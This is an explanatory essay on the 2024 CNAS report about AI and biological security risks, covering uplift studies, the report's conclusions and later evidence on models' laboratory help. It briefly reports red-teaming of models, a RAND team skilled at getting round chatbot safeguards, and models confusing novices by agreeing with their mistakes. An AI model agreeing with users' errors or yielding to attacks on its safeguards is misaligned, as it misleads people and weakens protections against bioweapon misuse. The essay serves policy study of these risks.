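# The 2024 CNAS Report on AI and Biological Security Risks

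## Warnings about AI and bioweapons, and the first tests of them, 2023 to mid-2024

*AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* examines how far artificial intelligence raises the risk of a biological catastrophe. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote the report for American policymakers, and CNAS published it in August 2024. They judged that AI had so far changed the risk only marginally. Public warnings over the previous year had been much starker, and a handful of small experiments had begun to test them.

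### The basic concepts

Foundation models are large general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Biological design tools are specialised models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological structures. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) argued that language models mainly widen access to existing knowledge, by explaining it to people who could not have found or understood it alone, while design tools mainly increase the maximum possible harm. A design tool might help people who are already skilled produce an agent worse than anything in nature, or one predictable enough to tempt a state that had previously found biological weapons too unreliable to use. The risks could also combine if a chatbot became the plain-language interface to a design tool. Sandbrink described most of this as speculative.

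This distinction matters for policy because safeguards on a chatbot don't prevent misuse of a biological design tool, and developers often publish those tools for anyone to download.

Neither kind of model makes anything physical, so an attacker would still need materials, and companies that make DNA to order are one source. DNA synthesis screening is the process by which these companies check what a customer orders and who the customer is. Screening was largely voluntary in 2023, and Sandbrink thought a mandatory baseline would be a particularly effective safeguard because synthesis turns a digital design into a physical object. Cloud labs, which are often automated, run experiments that customers order remotely. Biosecurity specialists worry that customers might use them to pay for skills they lack.

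Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing laboratory work and which is hard to write down. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had a trained virologist and access to relevant published methods but still failed. Sandbrink distinguished kinds of tacit knowledge that AI would affect to different degrees. A chatbot largely can't provide muscle memory, such as a steady hand with a pipette, at least until robots do the handling. It could more easily provide undocumented adjustments to a method, since somebody could put them into words. The same is true of knowledge that a team normally pools from several specialities.

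The last term, uplift, means how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a later review of the evidence, connects uplift to "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what existing tools already pose. A chatbot that repeats a dangerous fact from a public web page produces harmful information but provides very little uplift. The warnings of 2023 were mostly about what AI could help somebody do. Nobody had yet published a controlled test of whether it would help more than a search engine.

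### The warnings

The most specific warning came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), for a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing that July, he said that certain steps in causing biological harm require knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks", and that AI models could already fill in some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". He warned that a straightforward extrapolation over two to three years suggested a "substantial risk" that models would fill in all of them, which could greatly widen the range of people able to mount a large-scale attack.

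The extrapolation rested on three trends whose effects multiply. By Amodei's figures, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms was doubling every year. Together, these imply that the effective computing power used to train a model was growing roughly six- to twentyfold a year. The trends strongly support the claim that models would improve quickly in general, but they give weaker support to the prediction that models would acquire the specific biological expertise they lacked by a particular date.

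Drexel and Withers quote the forecast without Amodei's condition that the risk would arise "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". This condition makes the forecast harder to judge, since two to three years without an attack could mean that the trend was misjudged or that the safeguards worked. The warning worried senators from both parties at the hearing, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

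Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the research organisation RAND and a former National Security Council official, testified to a different Senate subcommittee in September 2023. CNAS quotes Alstott as saying that the classified record held "fairly recent close-ish calls" in which nonstate actors tried to use biological weapons on a strategic scale. This claim about terrorists' intentions and efforts doesn't mention AI, and only people with a clearance can check it. The hearing transcript, the US Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), records Alstott as saying, "Existing AI is already capable of assisting non-state actors with biological attacks". Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disagreed about how much this mattered. Murdick told the same senators that the information barrier was "already extremely low" and that other measures, such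 as screening DNA sequences, probably deserved higher priority. When asked about the danger, Alstott said that RAND was still working out how large it was and that an experiment comparing teams with and without AI was unfinished.

The two political leaders were less precise. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, feared there might be only a "small window" before AI transformed what bioterrorists could do, according to a September 2023 newspaper report that Drexel and Withers cite. Speaking publicly the next month in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) gave no timeframe, but warned that AI, if mishandled, "could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons". He objected that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, and announced a government AI Safety Institute to test it as well.

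In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech given in London on 1 November, US vice president Kamala Harris (2023) named "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions" alongside AI-enabled cyberattacks. She said people often call such threats existential because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity". Drexel and Withers join the two phrases with an ellipsis, so that the second reads as a claim about bioweapons alone. They also omit the next part of the speech, which described harms already under way, such as a pensioner losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm and a person being wrongfully imprisoned after biased facial recognition. Harris wanted the definition of AI safety to include those harms too.

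### Four early studies

Drexel and Withers cite four studies of whether language models could help someone acquire a biological weapon. The earliest, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), came out of a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. ("Dual-use" means usable for both beneficial and harmful ends.) Three groups of three or four non-scientists had an hour to use GPT-4 and other chatbots. The groups obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and an outline of how someone might acquire them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

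The one-hour exercise was limited evidence for that conclusion. It had no comparison group with a search engine, no scoring and no detailed record of the chats, and its evidence was what each group reported back. Soice and colleagues called it a "qualitative classroom exercise" and accepted that chatbots could not yet guide a beginner through reliably causing a pandemic. The exercise did show that the safeguards of the time were weak, since one group met no refusals.

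Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) outlined the research behind Amodei's testimony a day after the hearing. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months red teaming the company's model, or testing it as an adversary would, without the monitoring that covered the public version. The model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was rare in most areas but more common in a few, and larger models did better. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could help a malicious user work faster than with the internet alone, and judged the effect "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It withheld the details as too sensitive, so outsiders had no data to examine. It also listed a measured comparison with a search engine among the experiments still to run.

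RAND published a test of these warnings in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, gave 12 teams of three people seven weeks, and up to 80 hours a person, to plan an attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from summer 2023, which RAND did not name. Four biology experts and four security experts then rated the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational ratings (the square root of their product), so a very low rating on one pulled the score down even if the other was high.

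Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. The 0.22-point gap had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. No plan in the study was good enough to carry out. In debriefs, some participants complained that one of the models refused so many questions that they went back to Google, so the result reflects the models' safeguards as much as their knowledge.

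Of three extra teams, two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI. They came last and third from last of all 15, despite having a chatbot. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, scored highest, with 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed its score to diligent reading of the scientific literature rather than to the chatbot. They also cautioned that only four experts rated the plan, without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A team's membership seemed to affect its score more than access to a chatbot did, which is a serious problem for a trial with so few teams.

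OpenAI ran a larger trial, which tested individuals instead of teams, and reported it in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet and half also had GPT-4, in sessions of up to five hours. The experts' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants completed five research tasks covering the stages from idea to release, and specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

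Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41, though this may be partly because chatbots write long answers. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the uplift as "at most" mild. The trial's main weakness was its small size, about 25 people in each arm, which by OpenAI's own account meant it could detect only very large effects.

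### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

A difference is statistically significant if it is too large to put down to luck. With few participants, luck alone can produce large differences, so a real effect of moderate size will often not be significant. RAND's published scores imply a 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. The trial therefore could not exclude an improvement of 0.8 on an average of 3.5, which would be worth knowing about.

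OpenAI's result also depended on its statistical method. A trial that makes many comparisons is likely to find one that looks significant by chance, so OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Ten comparisons, for example, would lower it to 0.005. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone, without the correction. Critics objected to the correction, as Walsh (2024) recounted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It is normal scientific practice, because researchers usually want to avoid false alarms. But OpenAI conceded that in a test meant to give early warning of a dangerous capability, a missed alarm may be far worse than a false one.

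None of this makes the trials evidence of danger. Even if the gain of 0.88 points were real, it would be a gain in finding information, and OpenAI's staff were struck by how much dangerous material a quick search could already find. Yet Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Access to a laboratory and the skill to use it seem to limit attackers more than access to information does, and none of the four studies tested either. Walsh made a similar point against the other side, arguing that RAND and OpenAI had measured planning and information-gathering but worded their conclusions as though they had measured the risk of an attack.

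All four studies cover GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which developers have since surpassed several times. A later Anthropic trial, described in *Strategic warning for AI risk*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some uplift, although even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

### *Catalyzing Crisis*, June 2024

Two months before their report on biology, Drexel and Withers published *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer on large-scale AI risks. They objected to using "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposed sorting crises by how well a state can respond. An emergency calls for a local response and a disaster for a regional one. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response and is at first unmanageable or mismanaged, with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human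 extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. On this scale, a weapon that killed millions, the kind Harris had discussed under the heading of existential threats, would normally count as catastrophic. Drexel and Withers thought national security officials should concentrate on catastrophes, which the two considered less speculative and nearer in time. They added that current AI systems had not yet obviously changed such risks significantly in any one field.

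The primer also sets out four "dimensions of AI safety" that shape catastrophic risk:

- New capabilities are a source of danger when AI lets people do harmful things that they could not do before.
- Technical safety challenges are failures in the AI system itself, such as pursuing the wrong goal or giving way to a user who attacks its safeguards.
- Integrating AI into complex systems can disrupt high-risk operations, for instance because staff trust the AI too much or lose the skills to work without it.
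- The conditions of AI development include competition between companies and between states, weak safety cultures and too little spending on safety research.

In August, Drexel and Withers took biological risk through the same four headings.

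## What the report concluded in August 2024, and how it was received

Drexel and Withers started with biological risk without AI, because the difference AI makes depends on what was already holding attackers back. By the estimate in the report's introduction, COVID-19 killed nearly 29 million people, and a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza would kill 70 to 150 million at today's population.

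### Biological risk without AI

Drexel and Withers thought policymakers had paid too little attention to accidents by well-meaning scientists doing routine work with dangerous pathogens. The number of high-risk laboratories and the frequency of dangerous incidents were both growing. Drexel and Withers left open whether COVID-19 was one of those incidents.

Drexel and Withers thought a state was unlikely to launch a large-scale biological attack in the near term, even though the Soviet Union had run a huge bioweapons programme and the US State Department had concerns in 2024 about North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. Biological weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, and a state that uses one risks infecting its own army and people.

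Lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have been more willing than states to attempt biological attacks, but have mostly failed because the weapons are so difficult to build and use. States have generally had the means but not much of a motive. AI could raise the risk by giving states more of a motive or by making the weapons easier for nonstate groups to build and use.

Even without AI, new methods of editing, sequencing and synthesising genes were making both powerful weapons and serious accidents more feasible, because they let scientists alter organisms more precisely. Cloud labs added to the risk because some did not screen orders for malicious activity, though most did.

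### Why experts disagreed

Drexel and Withers described two camps among experts, who differed widely on how likely a nonstate attack was. The less worried camp argued that building, storing and spreading a biological weapon is far more complicated than most people realise, with many points at which a plan can fail, and noted that no major attack had come in recent decades despite constant warnings. The more worried camp cited experiments in which scientists had built powerful viruses from commercially available materials with apparent ease, and argued that the necessary knowledge and skill were becoming easier to get.

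Neither body of evidence is conclusive. A long period without a major attack could mean that attacks are very hard, or that few capable people have tried. RAND's count of only 36 biological attacks in 50 years suggests that attempts are rare. Trained scientists usually carry out the experiments, so the results are better evidence that the materials are obtainable than that a beginner could use them.

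The less worried view depends partly on the premise that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025) disputed this premise in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create "a false sense of security". One of their examples was a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined attacker can master difficult practical chemistry, but it is weaker evidence about biology, where the material is often alive and can fail for reasons that are hard to see.

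Drexel and Withers did not take a side in this debate. They found it less controversial that American biodefences could not cope with a large biological event, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. They could therefore recommend action without first settling how likely an attack was.

### What AI could change

The report then used the four dimensions of AI safety from *Catalyzing Crisis* as a checklist. One dimension, new capabilities, covered the two possibilities that had dominated the public warnings, that AI might help nonstate groups acquire a biological agent or help advanced actors design a more dangerous one.

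Technical failures could cause harm in two ways. Safeguards on a foundation model might fail to stop it from giving hazardous information to a malicious user. A model might also mislead a well-intentioned user, for instance by encouraging drug researchers to pursue a compound with unexpected side effects.

Using AI to run laboratories could introduce problems long seen in other automated systems. One that CNAS listed in the earlier primer is "tight coupling", in which the parts of a system depend on each other so closely that one error spreads quickly. Automated labs might also make it easier for nonspecialists to produce a biological agent, depending on the labs' safety checks.

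Finally, heavy investment could push companies and governments to put speed ahead of safety. Drexel and Withers thought this danger was especially acute in China. They had gone further in *Catalyzing Crisis*, writing that the "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating there was perhaps the most underappreciated aspect of the subject. They blamed the Communist Party's drive to accelerate AI, its record of mishandling crises and its censorship of information about accidents. Their argument is about institutions, and the summaries of the two reports don't support it with a comparison of Chinese and American accident records.

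Drexel and Withers had also argued in the primer that catastrophes are most likely when several such problems occur together. For example, a chatbot with weak safeguards is more dangerous if an automated lab will carry out whatever its user orders.

### How the concerns ranked

The "most pressing concern" for Drexel and Withers was that AI tools might soon help nonstate actors acquire biological agents faster. They were particularly worried about troubleshooting. In laboratory work, researchers design, build and test something, learn from the result and start again. Beginners get stuck when a test fails and they can't tell why. Unlike a search engine, which finds what has already been published, a chatbot can respond to a description of the particular failure and suggest what to change, as an experienced colleague would.

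The report called these abilities "budding" and the help available in 2024 marginal. It added that attackers would still face other significant hurdles, which people often underestimate. The four early studies it cited support this assessment of 2024 better than its prediction about what would happen "soon". The best support for that prediction was Anthropic's observation that larger models did better. None of the four studies measured how much a chatbot helps when an experiment goes wrong.

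Drexel and Withers ranked weapons aimed at particular genetic groups or places lower, calling them speculative because scientists would first have to overcome several technical challenges, which might prove insoluble. They still took the possibility seriously, because precision would remove states' main reason for avoiding biological weapons. A government able to spare its own population might use disease to damage a rival's food supply or start a health crisis from which the rival was unlikely to recover. The same techniques might also produce viruses optimised to spread and kill, which would be more destructive than existing weapons.

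The ranking therefore reflects how soon each danger might arrive, and the more distant dangers may well be larger. The summary gives no method for weighing a nearer, smaller danger against a more distant, larger one, which an official would need to divide up a budget.

CNAS's press release blurred the distinction. It described targeted weapons and help for terrorists, then said that "these capabilities remain speculative", apparently meaning both (CNAS, 2024). It also left out the judgment that AI's effect had so far been marginal.

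### Four capabilities to watch

Drexel and Withers called trying to predict exactly how and when the risks would develop "a fool's errand", given the uncertainty about scientific progress in both AI and biotechnology. Instead, they named four capabilities for experts and policymakers to monitor, which correspond roughly to the ranked concerns as follows.

| Capability to monitor | Concern it bears on | Judgment in August 2024 |
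|---|---|---|
| How well foundation models give experimental instructions for advanced biology | Nonstate groups acquiring an agent | Most pressing, though AI's help was still marginal |
| How far cloud labs and automation reduce the need for laboratory skill | Nonstate groups acquiring an agent | Most pressing, though AI's help was still marginal |
| Dual-use research on how people's genes affect their susceptibility to infectious disease | Weapons aimed at genetic groups | Speculative |
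| Dual-use research on the precise engineering of viruses | Targeted weapons, and viruses optimised for harm | Speculative |

Chatbot instructions and lab automation are worth watching together because progress in one might make little difference until the other improves too. A chatbot can explain a procedure but can't perform it. An automated lab can, but somebody has to specify the procedure first.

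The two research fields are harder to monitor because both have obvious medical uses. Knowing why some people are more susceptible to an infection could help doctors protect them, so rapid growth in that field is not in itself a warning sign. Monitors would need specialist knowledge to judge which results made a weapon more feasible.

The list largely leaves out accidents, since none of the four capabilities directly measures laboratory safety or the pressure to cut corners. Yet Drexel and Withers opened by complaining that policymakers underrate accidents, and they found several ways AI might cause more of them.

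LaLonde, Tobias and Tsang (2024) also proposed indicators to monitor, rather than dates, in *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology*, a study for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

### Amodei's forecast as an example

In July 2023, Amodei warned that AI might greatly widen the range of possible attackers within two to three years. Drexel and Withers quoted this warning in their introduction as one of several serious claims, and asked whether such claims were true.

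Past failed attempts suggested that nonstate groups lacked ability more than will, so AI would have to supply the ability. Early studies suggested that it did not supply much. From this evidence, Drexel and Withers cautiously concluded that foundation models "may soon be able to" help people acquire biological agents faster.

That is a weaker claim than Amodei's. It has no date, and speeding up an attacker's work does not necessarily widen the range of people who could succeed. A tool could save a trained biologist several months without enabling more people to carry out an attack.

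The main things to watch would then be the quality of models' experimental instructions and how much skill automated labs still required of their customers. The corresponding action was to test foundation models regularly and rigorously on every stage of making and using a weapon. If the models performed better on these tests, that would be a reason to move towards Amodei's view.

The summary does not specify how much better they would have to be. Suppose a trial found that beginners with a chatbot completed 50 percent more laboratory tasks than beginners without one. One official might call this marginal because most of the beginners still failed to finish, while another might call it the change that Drexel and Withers had told people to watch for.

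Amodei's forecast could at least be checked in July 2026, when its three years ran out. That month the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, published *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), which describes language models as now able to give "meaningful technical guidance" throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. It is hard to say whether this would have surprised Drexel and Withers, because their phrase "may soon" is compatible with almost any rate of progress.

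### The missing thresholds

The report's subtitle is "Capabilities, Thresholds, and Interventions". A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or government commits to stronger safeguards. The executive summary and introduction list capabilities and interventions, but they give no probabilities and no such thresholds. The closest thing to a threshold is a suggestion that government consider licensing a narrow set of biological design tools if potentially catastrophic capabilities "begin to materialize", with no test for deciding when that has happened.

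The descriptions of the four capabilities have the same gap. They rely on words of degree, such as "effectively", "advanced" and "progress", so an official reading them would know what to look at but not when to act. Some companies were already trying to be more specific. CNAS had noted in *Catalyzing Crisis* that Anthropic adopted a policy in 2023 requiring safety standards to match a model's potential for catastrophic risk.

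Words like "marginal" are especially unreliable for describing rare, severe events. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an attack killing a million people is 1 in 10,000 each year. The expected toll, the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, is 100 deaths a year. If AI doubled the chance, the expected toll would rise to 200. A reader could fairly call this change marginal, since the annual probability rose by only a hundredth of a percentage point, or a doubling of the risk. The summary does not make clear whether Drexel and Withers meant "marginal" in absolute or relative terms.

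Two months before the report came out, *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) presented more formal quantitative and qualitative frameworks for evaluating such risks.

There is a reasonable case for leaving probabilities out. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI was changing so fast, that any figure would have been largely guesswork, and officials might have given it too much weight. But that reasoning doesn't apply to thresholds, which don't require estimating the chance of an attack. A threshold could be the point at which beginners with a chatbot perform a set of harmless laboratory tasks as well as trained students do.

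Governments had not settled the question either. Later in 2024, the *Nature* commentary *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024) urged them to decide faster which risks deserved most attention and what would count as adequate testing. In April 2025, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) was still proposing that Congress pass legislation to develop evaluation standards.

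### Reception

CNAS held an online panel about the report on 21 August 2024, eight days after publication. Drexel hosted the three guests named in the announcement, CNAS's *Virtual Event* (2024). Anita Cicero, deputy director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, co-wrote the *Nature* commentary. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University had argued in a 2014 book that weapons programmes depend on expertise and organisation as well as materials, a view close to the less worried camp's. Stephanie Guerra was a senior adviser at the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, a government body set up to evaluate AI models.

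The panel's questions included where risks were really changing and where people had exaggerated them. The choice of guests suggests that CNAS wanted specialists from different backgrounds to discuss the report, but their attendance doesn't show that they agreed with it. In the announcement, CNAS describes its own report as "clear-eyed".

The Homeland Security Digital Library (HSDL), a collection of policy documents, posted a short notice, *Impact of AI on National Biosecurity*, that summarises the report's concerns and the four capabilities without evaluating either. It omits the report's judgment that AI's effects had been marginal, so someone who read only the notice would probably be more alarmed than Drexel and Withers intended. HSDL had posted a similar notice, *AI and Catastrophic Risks for National Security*, about the earlier primer, which suggests that it was routinely cataloguing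 new publications.

BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, made an audio version of the CNAS report for a podcast of resources from its courses and described the report neutrally. The podcast includes blog posts and papers as well as core readings, so students may not have been required to read the report. The audio version is modest evidence that course organisers found the report useful for teaching, but not that they thought its conclusions were correct.

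*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists more than 500 references, also cite the CNAS report. These citations do not necessarily imply endorsement, and some later writers have cited Drexel and Withers, among other sources, only for the general point that AI's growing abilities could contribute to weapons development.

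No detailed independent review of the report seems to exist, so there is very little evidence that outside experts praised it for matching its confidence to the strength of the evidence. The best outside support for its verdict of "marginal" is indirect. Four months after the report, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research on AI and biological risk, found much of it immature or speculative, and saw no immediate danger from the models of the time. Their findings agree with the report's verdict, but they drew on much of the same small body of studies. By the summer of 2025, the tone in Washington was more urgent. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, opens with the judgment that the barriers to bioterrorism were already falling and would fall faster as AI and biotechnology advanced.

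## Evidence since then on the four capabilities the report said to watch

Since August 2024, researchers have tested chatbots' laboratory advice much more thoroughly. Public evidence on lab automation and virus engineering has also grown, though most of it comes from demonstrations by specialists. There is hardly any public evidence on genetic susceptibility.

### Experimental instructions from foundation models

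Peppin and colleagues found no immediate danger in December 2024, but they based this on very few studies. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in three of the four chatbot studies they compared. They knew of no experiment on whether better access to information helps people with the later stages of an attack, and they asked for research on the whole process, including materials, laboratories and skills.

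In spring 2025 the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures troubleshooting, the ability that had particularly worried Drexel and Withers. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, many of which include an image. The questions cover practical lab problems but leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, they stump expert virologists even when the virologists can use the internet.

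*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, the leading model, answered 43.8% of troubleshooting questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions within their own areas of expertise. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 outscored 94% of the experts. The result undermines the idea that people can learn to troubleshoot only through years of lab work. But o3 still got more than half of the questions wrong, and a beginner might not be able to tell which answers were wrong.

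The test also covers only part of what an attacker would need. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a later AI model, says the test measures relevant virology knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

Scores have kept rising. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (summer 2026) shows a clear increase over successive generations of models on its index, which combines several tests. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors, but only because their safeguards make them refuse risky questions.

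Models also help beginners with biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with language models did better than beginners with only the internet, and in some cases better than experts. Chan and colleagues reported a roughly fourfold gain in accuracy over the internet-only group.

### A trial in a real laboratory

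None of this shows that a beginner could do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether beginners could in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they used cannot replicate by itself.

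The study randomly assigned 76 people to a control group that had the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to a group that had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals were less of a problem than in RAND's earlier study. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

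Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on some other measures. On one core task, growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

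They pooled all five tasks and estimated that a chatbot makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots make success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The main result is imprecise. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the data are compatible with a rate of up to about 17% with it. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but only weak evidence against a smaller effect that might still matter.

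The participants' records suggest why the chatbots helped so little. On the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong answers, which beginners would have struggled to recognise. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show careful handling.

Developers have since released several generations of models, and no public trial of similar size seems to have tested them in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues also supplied the lab and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and did not ask anyone to do the work from start to finish.

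The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives one indication of how large an effect would be alarming. Its forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is informed guesswork, but it is closer to a usable threshold than anything in the CNAS summary.

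### What developers decided about their own models

Anthropic tightened its safeguards as a precaution before the trial began. In its 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4, an account of the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold for "AI Safety Level 3" protections, though it had not shown this. Those protections are for models that could "substantially increase" the ability of people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that in internal tests Opus 4 had advised novices more effectively than earlier models, according to a press report that the Longterm Wiki reproduces.

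OpenAI's position moved the same way. In December 2025 it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices "create severe biological harm", as Transformer reported.

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds, CB-1 for help with existing chemical or biological weapons and the higher CB-2 for help with novel ones. In June Anthropic (2026) placed Claude Mythos 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That is hard to reconcile with calling AI's effect marginal, at least for this kind of attacker.

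In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same two verdicts. Anthropic said the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and that these limited its ability to replace scarce human experts.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, included an exercise in which people used the model on research problems for up to 16 hours. One problem concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were. Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

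The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have changed it. He also doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. His complaint about the missing score also applies to the CNAS list.

The higher threshold, CB-2, has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test sounds harder to meet, so "below CB-2" may not mean the same thing before and after the change.

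### Why scores, trials and decisions disagree

A benchmark measures how well a model answers when an expert has already worked out the right question. In a trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran, a beginner has to work out what to ask, judge the answer and carry it out by hand. A model can therefore outscore virologists on a test and still be little help to a student who doesn't know which detail of a failed experiment to mention.

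Developers' decisions also depend on how much they are willing to risk being wrong. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model would help a novice cause a pandemic. A scientist could correctly report that nobody has demonstrated such an effect, but the company would still have good reason to add safeguards. When a company says "We could not rule it out", it is describing the limits of its tests as well as the model.

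Transformer reported that in tests by Google and Anthropic, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, sometimes by agreeing with their mistakes. Most of the biosecurity specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. If they are right, a trial restricted to novices could miss the larger danger.

Developers have test results that outsiders can't see, so their decisions may reflect better evidence than the published trials. They also have commercial reasons both to describe their models as powerful and to avoid restricting them. It is hard to know which way these incentives bias their judgments, if at all.

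### Cloud labs and automation

Automation has progressed most on individual, well-defined tasks. Chan and colleagues describe a robotic system that grows cells on its own about as well as people do by hand. They also describe three experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. The model did well on a task where chatbots had served Hong's beginners badly, but specialists designed the robot experiments, and a beginner might not have known what to ask for.

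AI can improve a procedure as well as carry it out. OpenAI worked with a biosecurity start-up, Red Queen Bio, to have GPT-5 optimise a harmless laboratory protocol over several rounds of experiments. This is the cycle of designing, testing and learning that Drexel and Withers thought AI might speed up. OpenAI pointed out that biology, unlike mathematics, advances mostly through physical experiments.

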